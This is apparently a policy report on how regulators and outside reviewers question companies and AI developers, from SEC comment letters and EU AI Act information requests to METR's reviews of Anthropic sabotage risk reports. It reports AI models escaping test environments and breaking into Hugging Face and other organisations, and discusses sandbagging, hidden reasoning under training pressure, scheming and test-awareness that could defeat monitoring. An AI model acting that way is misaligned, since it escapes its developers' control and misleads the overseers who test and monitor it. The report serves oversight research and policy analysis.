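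Cazier and colleagues studied 33,725 annual reports and found that the SEC was less likely to question risk descriptions that used phrases common in the company's industry, even though it tells companies to avoid boilerplate. The difference between companies with little standard language and those with a lot was small, at about 0.5%. The researchers suspect that SEC staff, who specialise by industry, come to see the usual wording as adequate. A director at a large accounting firm told them that the firm catalogues SEC comments and can use them to predict which clients will receive a letter, so an industry can learn to fit its answers to the regulator's questions.

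### Does better wording mean better substance?

A company that warns investors about "natural disasters" is using boilerplate. If it says that its only factory stands on a flood plain, investors learn something they can check, but the disclosure doesn't make the factory any less likely to flood. Brown and colleagues' measure can detect the more specific wording, but not whether the company has protected the factory.

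Other studies measured more substantive effects. Johnston and Petacchi (2017), in *Regulatory Oversight of Financial Reporting*, found that more than 17% of the cases they studied led to an immediate amended filing, often with changes to the financial statements or their footnotes. Another study linked SEC letters to higher tax payments (University of Kansas School of Business, *SEC comment letters improved disclosures and tax payments, study finds*, 2017). Duro and colleagues found that companies reviewed publicly later relied less on accounting estimates that managers can adjust to flatter their profits, and were less likely to have to correct their accounts, than companies reviewed privately.

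The evidence is mixed overall. A University of Alabama thesis, *Is the character of SEC comment letters relevant to recipients?*, notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether companies change their behaviour after receiving a letter. Li's *Determinants and Consequences of SEC Comment Letters* concludes that the letters can improve financial reporting, but also finds side effects such as higher audit fees and more insider trading.

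More specific wording is therefore good evidence of better disclosure, but only weak evidence that the company itself is better. A specific answer is useful to a safety regulator mainly because someone can test it. The accounting studies also concern records that auditors already check, so they may overstate what letters would achieve where nobody audits the answers.

### Facebook's misleading answer

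In 2014, Facebook needed the European Commission's approval to buy WhatsApp. The Commission wanted to know whether Facebook could match people's accounts on the two services, because combining the data might strengthen its position in advertising. Facebook said twice, in its application and in reply to a request for information, that it could not match accounts automatically and reliably. The Commission approved the purchase.

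In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts. The Commission then found that matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined the company €110 million. Facebook said the errors were not intentional, but the Commission considered them at least negligent.

The Commission asked a specific question twice, but it did not discover the truth until WhatsApp announced its plans. It let the approval stand because in 2014 it had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts. That precaution probably protected the decision better than the threat of a fine did. The fine was less than 1% of the roughly $19 billion Facebook had agreed to pay for WhatsApp, and it came more than two years after the purchase. The EU's AI Act also allows fines for AI developers that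 give misleading answers.

### Which remedies have the best evidence?

Publishing reviews comes first here because Duro and colleagues could compare public reviews with private ones across many companies. They measured the quality of financial reporting, so the benefit for safety arguments is an inference.

The second thing that reduces evasive answers is follow-up questioning. The clearest example is Hitachi-GE's new source term for the UK ABWR. The eSafety reports also show improvements at several companies over 18 months, but they have no comparison group. Follow-up works less well against a confident false answer, such as Facebook's second reply, unless the regulator can check the answer independently.

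Specific questions rank third only because nobody seems to have tested them directly, such as by sending vague questions to some companies and precise ones to others. In practice, the other remedies depend on specific questions. For example, eSafety could fault Google for supplying combined figures because it had asked about individual services.

The evidence for comparing companies is more mixed. Moderators at Meta's Threads responded to reports of abuse in a median of 33 minutes, while Meta's WhatsApp took about 27 hours. Figures like these make a slow company look bad, and they make it harder for Apple to argue that nobody could supply such a number. But reviewers should compare measurements rather than wording, as SEC staff may do, because comparing wording can reward companies that copy their competitors.

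Of the ways to get better answers, penalties have the weakest evidence. X resisted a small fine for three years, and the prospect of a much larger one did not stop Facebook from misleading the Commission. Penalties may work better than these two cases suggest, because nobody can count the evasive answers that fear of a fine prevented. A regulator also needs some penalty to make answering compulsory, and one that grew each day a question went unanswered would deter more companies.

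## What can AI regulators demand, and what have their first requests brought?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine an AI developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for a misleading answer. The limit was 1% when Facebook misled the Commission about WhatsApp. The Commission sent its first questions to AI developers within weeks of gaining this power, and in early December it was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

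These powers come from the EU's AI Act, which does not require developers to get approval before releasing general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers must keep technical documentation, follow copyright rules and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for developers of the most powerful models, called models with systemic risk. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance.

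### From a conversation to a recall

The mildest step is a structured dialogue, in which the AI Office talks to the developer before demanding anything. The Act sets no fine for declining to take part.

The next step is a formal request for information under *Article 91* of the Act. The European Commission can ask for the documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

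The company's legal representatives must supply the answer. Authorised lawyers may do so for them, but the company remains fully responsible for any errors. The Act does not require the engineers who know the facts to sign anything.

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of national governments. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, without sending a request first. The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that gives a boilerplate answer therefore risks a fine and also gives the regulator legal grounds to test its model.

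Under Article 93, the Commission can "request" measures, and a developer that ignores a request may be fined. The Commission can tell a developer to comply with the rules on documentation and copyright. It can also demand measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. In the most extreme case, it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A developer may instead offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, which the Commission can make binding and then close the matter.

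*Article 101* caps fines at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives a lower cap of 1% or €7.5 million for failing to answer a request, but the text of Article 101 sets a single cap for all offences. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently and let it respond to preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

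The Commission probably cannot impose a penalty that grows each day. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules for setting the amount, but the sentence that grants the power to impose penalties mentions only fines.

The AI Office also has few people to read the answers. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

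### What the rules of July 2026 add

The Act left many procedural details to later rules. The Commission adopted some of those rules on 20 July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Much of the regulation does not apply to ordinary requests for information.

| Rule | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| The Commission specifies the access it needs, the tools and the deadline | Evaluations |
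| The Commission checks the independence of outside experts | Evaluations |
| The Commission can order urgent interim measures | Before fine proceedings open |
| The developer gets at least 21 days to reply, in at most 50 pages | Replies to preliminary findings |
| The developer must justify confidentiality claims if asked | Fine proceedings |
| The developer must request an extension before the deadline and give reasons | All deadlines the Commission sets |
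| Unreadable files count as not received | All digital submissions |

The access rules let the Commission ask for a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure that runs it, and any access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record the evaluation, which helps keep the test questions secret.

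When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. A ban might leave very few candidates, since many people who know how to test these models have worked for the companies that make them.

Interim measures are the closest the EU system comes to requiring approval before release. The Commission can use them to keep a model off the market before it opens fine proceedings, if the case is urgent and there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer broke the Act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. But it must still show a probable breach, whereas the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission could refuse Oklo a licence simply because the company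 had not supplied enough information.

The 50-page limit allows at most 235,000 characters, or roughly 40,000 words, excluding annexes that only contain evidence. It does not apply to replies under Article 91, so a developer could answer a request for information with thousands of pages. The regulation also specifies no minimum or maximum time for those replies. The Commission sets each deadline and, before extending one, must consider whether the delay would harm the investigation. European medicines regulators let extensions become routine under a rule that also required a justification, so the effect of this rule will depend largely on how strictly the AI Office applies it.

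A developer gains little by stalling until the time limit for a fine runs out. The Commission has five years to impose one, and every request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

The rule on confidentiality addresses one of the evasions the SEC encountered. In fine proceedings, the Commission can require a company to justify each claim that a document is secret and to describe what it has blacked out. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

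### The Model Report

The AI Office can start from the reports that developers send it under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code, published in July 2025, offers developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must send the AI Office a Model Report for each model with systemic risk, normally by the time they release the model. They can take up to 15 more working days if they act in good faith and send an interim report first.

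The Model Report comes close to a safety case. The developer must describe the model and explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins. It must also describe foreseeable conditions in which this justification would no longer hold. These conditions are the "rebuttals" in Toulmin's scheme, and if a developer leaves them out, the regulator can see that it hasn't answered the question.

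The report must also cover how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the risks, and include any reports from independent evaluators. For each relevant test, the developer supplies at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The samples let the AI Office see whether a low score reflects a harmless model or a badly designed test. But five samples will usually miss a rare failure. If a model misbehaves in 2% of trials, the chance that all five samples look fine is 0.98⁵, or about 90%.

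Developers must update the report when they have reason to think its justification no longer holds. For their most capable models, they must generally update it at least every six months. The AI Office does not approve the report, but it can question developers about it under Article 91.

According to Christoph, companies that have not signed the Code, most prominently Meta, can expect more requests and must supply more detail. This gives companies a reason to sign. It could also lead the AI Office to ask signatories too little, even though the Code does not change their incentive to leave weaknesses out of a report.

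### The first requests

Before August, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once it had the power.

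In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had told the Commission before going public, and an official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally, according to a report on the website of Euronext, a stock exchange operator.

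The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple request", although it can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer. The Commission must adopt a formal decision to make a reply compulsory. The AI Act does not distinguish between simple requests and compulsory ones. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not answering. The Commission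 may therefore be giving companies a second chance that the Act does not require.

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Euractiv reports that these requests were about copyright, and that only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security. This fits Mätzler's account of extra questions for some recipients.

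Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. She said the security questions also covered how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outsiders' security recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A month later, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to a summary of that report in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient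 and then sent formal requests.

Both companies replied. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far sent only requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

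Proceedings could take years. In December 2023, the Commission opened a case against X under its law on online platforms, and it imposed the first fine, €120 million, two years later.

### One round of questions or two?

The Commission probably sent two sets of questions, a general one in August and, in the autumn, one about the break-ins, but press reports do not always distinguish them.

Virkkunen's statements in October seem to refer to the August requests. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October that she had named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients, along with several unnamed Chinese companies. The article presents this as new detail about the requests to more than 30 companies. Two days later, in a speech in Dublin, she listed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use as the subjects of the requests.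 *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that she had given the same three subjects when describing the "first requests" on 9 October. These subjects match what she told Euractiv in August.

The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for additional information, according to an article in the news outlet Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg describes similar questions about the break-ins and dates them to October.

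The main difficulty is that Euronews, in its report of 14 October, linked the requests Virkkunen mentioned in Dublin to the break-ins. Either Euronews treated two separate sets of requests as one, or the questions about the break-ins had already been sent by then.

Most of the questions in the second set were on new subjects, so it is unclear whether the set was a follow-up to inadequate answers, like ONR's queries to Hitachi-GE. No report mentions the AI Office sending back an answer to the August requests and asking for a better one. The closest it has come to identifying a deficiency is its judgement about the voluntary documents, but it has not said publicly what they lacked, so other developers cannot learn from the judgement and outsiders cannot tell whether the later replies supplied what was missing.

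Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. In their open letter, which Uuk also summarises, they warn that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including those about evaluation results.

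### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Commission had no right to ask about the break-ins. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service, and Bot Mutiny says the break-ins happened at that stage. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service.

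A Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

Scannell's reading of the exemption is plainer, because the exemption depends on whether the developer has released the model, not on what harm the model does. The virus comparison explains why the EU might want a rule for escapes, but it does not show that the Act contains one. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this gives the Commission little support, because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape fits that description poorly.

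The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If the exemption covered everything before release, the word "development" would add little to the article. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which seems to be the same argument. OpenAI also notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to an earlier Euractiv headline, but a company may report an incident out of caution without accepting that the law applies.

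Both companies also sell models in the EU that the Act plainly covers. If a company uses the same security team and containment methods for released and unreleased models, the Commission can ask about that team and those methods to assess the released models. Its legal basis would be weaker if it asked only about an unreleased model. Article 91 covers information needed to assess compliance, so if a court decided that the Act did not apply to the tests, the Commission could not easily fine a company for an incomplete answer about them.

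### How EU courts limit questions

No court has yet ruled on a request under the AI Act, but the Commission has used similar powers against cartels for decades. Two judgments from those cases are likely to guide the courts.

In March 2011, the European Commission ordered the German company HeidelbergCement to answer a very long questionnaire about a suspected cartel. The Commission had begun inspecting cement companies more than two years earlier and had already sent HeidelbergCement other questions. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled the order because its explanation of the suspected offence was too brief, vague and generic for the company to tell whether the information was necessary for the investigation. The court accepted that a regulator may know little at the start, but found that by 2011 the Commission knew enough to be more precise.

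The Commission therefore has to explain repeated requests better as it learns more. In August 2026, it was probably enough for a request to give its purpose as assessing compliance with Article 55. After two companies have described their break-ins and answered one set of questions, a further request should say which risk or duty it concerns. The comparison with the cement case is imperfect, because that case involved a binding order and a suspected offence. Article 91 does not require the Commission to suspect anything, but it does require the Commission to state a purpose.

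The other judgment, from 1989, concerned the French chemical company Orkem. The Court of Justice held that the Commission may compel a company to state facts and hand over documents, even if these help to prove an offence. But the Commission may not compel answers that amount to admitting the offence, because it must prove the offence itself. The court allowed questions about who had attended meetings between producers, but struck out others, including a request that Orkem describe the concerted steps taken to support price increases.

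The AI Office could therefore demand the logs showing when an agent left its test environment, and the messages in which staff discussed the incident. It could not compel a developer to confirm that it had failed to assess the risk. It is less clear whether the Office could compel a developer to explain why it thought its containment was adequate. Asking for the risk assessment the developer wrote at the time would be safer, since Orkem does not protect existing documents.

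### What American states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

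Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground.

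SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to question what it receives. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and has a general power to subpoena documents. But an attorney general normally uses a subpoena to investigate a suspected violation. If a developer files a summary that is true but contains little information, no one is responsible for sending it back.

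New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the Californian law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The office may prove the more important difference, because it can write rules and so could set up a procedure for follow-up questions.

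Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents about safety incidents. These demands work much like subpoenas, and a court can enforce them. The FTC is mainly concerned with whether a company has deceived or harmed consumers, so a developer could satisfy it on that point and still have a poor safety case.

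### The Commons committee and Anthropic

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask about the basis for redactions in a report by METR, an independent evaluation group. The report was about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic had given METR internal data.

A week later, Anthropic refused to supply either the unredacted report or the missing information. Its reply in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) says that the missing material is highly commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

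In its refusal, Anthropic said plainly what it would not do and admitted the downside. But it gave the same general reason for all the redactions, so the committee cannot tell whether a given redacted passage contains a trade secret or an awkward finding.

Commons committees can order people to produce documents, but they rarely use this power against companies and have little means of enforcing it abroad. In November 2018, another committee used the power to obtain internal Facebook documents from the founder of an American software company who was visiting London. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had repeatedly declined to appear before that committee.

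Commercial sensitivity would be a weaker defence against the European Commission, because Article 91 makes no exception for it. The Commission has to keep trade secrets confidential, but it can still demand to see them. Byrne's committee could make a milder request, borrowed from the EU's rules for fine proceedings, and ask Anthropic for a short, non-confidential description of each redaction. Anthropic could provide this without revealing the secret to competitors, so a refusal would be harder to justify.

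## What have outside reviewers learned by questioning AI developers repeatedly?

METR, the nonprofit behind the redacted report that the Commons committee wanted to see, cannot compel a company to answer either. But since 2025 Anthropic has repeatedly let METR read private versions of its risk reports, which resemble safety cases, and question its staff. METR then publishes what changed and what it still disputes. In 2026 another group reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case but had very little contact with the company. Comparing that review with METR's gives some idea of what follow-up questions add.

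### The assurances METR sought for GPT-5

An outside tester sees how a model behaves in tests but usually not how the developer trained it. If the developer had trained the model to hide a skill, a low score would not show that the model lacked it. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it therefore asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" about such possibilities. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

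METR left the exact wording and some details of the list out of its public report on GPT-5, as Sato, who works there, explained on the forum LessWrong. But it soon used a similar list with Anthropic and printed those questions in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each of ten statements, with a brief explanation. They included:

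- The model had no training aimed at silently reducing an ability covered by Anthropic's safety thresholds.
- Training did not penalise the model for writing down thoughts about deception, scheming or cheating.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in a test at any point in its training.
- METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally.
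- Anthropic knew nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities might be.

Each of the first four would undermine METR's test results if false, so they are defeaters in the form of a questionnaire. The last covers questions METR did not think to ask.

METR could not punish Anthropic for a false answer, so it looked for ways to check the answers it received. It asked Anthropic to let employees read them, and got permission to interview employees who had not yet seen them. It managed only one interview before publishing. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers, but one interview is weak evidence that they were accurate. METR could not publish the answers.

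### How a second question corrected a wrong answer

Anthropic's draft report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. One of its three main claims was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people or software can check it for signs of bad intent.

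Training can weaken this safeguard. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating without mentioning it. The written reasoning would show no sign of cheating in either case, so METR needed to know how much of this kind of pressure Anthropic had put on the reasoning.

In the checklist, Anthropic answered that the amount of pressure was negligible. METR asked for more detail. When Anthropic investigated, it found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about how it had dealt with such pressure in Opus 4 and two newer models.

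The wrong answer seems to have been an internal miscommunication, because the people who completed the checklist did not have an accurate account of the training. Anthropic found the error itself and told METR, which it probably would not have done if it had meant to mislead. METR's first question was precise but still got a confident wrong answer. Likewise, Facebook gave the European Commission the same false answer twice. METR's second question, unlike the first, asked for the details behind the answer, so somebody at Anthropic had to check.

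The correction affected METR's review. One of its three remaining significant objections was that Opus 4 might conceal bad goals without ever writing about them, especially after this sort of training pressure. METR still agreed that the risk of sabotage was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

METR had asked for more detail on four other subjects. Anthropic supplied evidence on the accuracy of its monitoring and on a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model. It said it had received no whistleblower reports of violations of its policy in this area. It gave a little information at first, and more later, about how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, but METR could not verify the estimates directly.

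An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists three significant and nine minor ones, some of them new. These counts are only a rough measure of progress, because METR decided what to count as an issue and when to drop one.

### More than two dozen questions about Opus 4.6

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic sent METR its sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages it planned to redact from the public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* says that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about the sabotage report, some over several messages. The table shows five subjects on which the answers affected METR's opinion.

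| Subject | What Anthropic told METR privately | Effect on METR's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Whether training tasks reward seeking power | More results from an automated scan, which had failed on 4% of the tasks, and a human check of those | Issue reduced from significant to minor |
| Whether the model writes about its decisions to cheat on impossible tasks | It generally does | Issue removed |
| The model's score on a test of rare, deliberate failures, which the report omitted | The score was low | Issue removed |
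| Why the model refused safety research less often than earlier models | An explanation, not published | Issue removed |
| The model's high score on a test of completing hidden side tasks | The test had flaws, and the true score was probably lower | Less worry about this result, more about the other experiments |

Several of these points needed only a short answer. Anthropic had omitted the score on the rare-failure test because it thought the model had not shown its full ability there. That was a reasonable concern, but a reader of the report would not have known whether the score was high or low.

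METR sent its draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. In response, METR dropped two of its eight significant objections and six of its 15 minor ones. One of the dropped significant objections was that the report focused mainly on bad goals that come from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, although other stages could also produce them.

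METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes two larger disagreements that remained after the revision. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how much this affected its results. Anthropic's report also contained little evidence about the upper limit of Opus 4.6's abilities. METR therefore remained uncertain about the claim that the model could not hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, although it agreed that the overall risk was very low.

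The main evidence on that upper limit was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had originally said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR suspected that being singled out had put pressure on them. They may have misread the question, but an employer that asks again only after unwelcome answers will get fewer of them. The result would have been easier to trust if Anthropic had also followed up with some of the 11 who gave the welcome answer.

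METR published both its original and its updated review, and advises readers to use the original because it assesses the report as Anthropic first sent it. The FAA, by contrast, keeps only the latest version in its issue papers when either side significantly changes its position. METR's practice lets readers see how strong Anthropic's argument was before anyone challenged it.

METR did the same in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's case that its models could not yet automate research and development. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

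### What Anthropic did not know

Anthropic's answers about Opus 4.6 could not have mentioned a break-in that the company had not yet discovered. Anthropic had found the three break-ins it disclosed in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 test records. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, it came across a set that the search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that those records revealed a fourth break-in, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

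As far as the published account shows, METR had not asked whether there was a fourth incident. Anthropic found it because someone had to gather the raw records for an outsider. A regulator that asks for records as well as explanations may therefore learn things that the developer's experts would have sincerely denied.

### A review with almost no follow-up

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have a basic understanding of its own situation to cause such harm. DeepMind used its test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

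*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers asked it no questions in between.

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used a method called Assurance 2.0, which looks for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) at each step. Everyone read the case alone first, so that the group would not settle too early on one opinion. Two members then each checked half of the argument and criticised the other's work. The team also drew up its own list of ways the model could cause harm, and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that DeepMind's case was inadequate.

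The safety case left several basic points unclear. It did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory that people might attach to it, or whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release. DeepMind could probably have clarified most of these points in an afternoon.

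The evidence had problems too. One premise was that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind described its support for this premise as threat modelling and examples, but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph of assertion. They offered two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes.

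The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could also reply that both incidents were accidents, while its argument was about deliberate sabotage. But an update that did so much damage by accident could presumably have done it on purpose, and it got through without anyone needing to be stealthy.

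The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on the tasks tested, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use.

The reviewers say that a closer exchange with DeepMind would have let them reject the safety case quickly, on grounds they found very early, and ask for the missing material before going further. They wanted DeepMind's full analysis of how harm might occur and its description of the system. Instead they spent time writing their own versions, which may differ from DeepMind's. The NRC made a similar choice with Oklo when it accepted an application with known gaps instead of first insisting on the missing parts.

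The comparison with METR's reviews is suggestive but imperfect, because METR and the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case examined different companies' arguments, and DeepMind may have meant its case only as research. Both groups found important weaknesses by reading carefully, but only METR could find out whether a gap in the document was also a gap in the developer's evidence. The other reviewers did benefit from working alone, because a team that lists hazards before seeing the developer's list is less likely to share the developer's blind spots.

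### How fast is Anthropic's research going?

METR's most extensive questioning of a developer examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on computing, staffing, AI use and test scores, including scores for unreleased models.

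*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

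Readers can examine only part of the reviewers' reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its broadest conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

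The public part includes an analysis of benchmark scores that depends heavily on judgement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports an estimated speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method, and 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but outsiders cannot redo that estimate because they cannot see some of the evidence behind it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow further progress. Outsiders who doubt these conclusions can only decide how far to trust METR.

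### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access revealed a difference between two versions of the same document. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, says AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The news service Benzinga repeated this in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The private version was less definite. As Brinsa describes it, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

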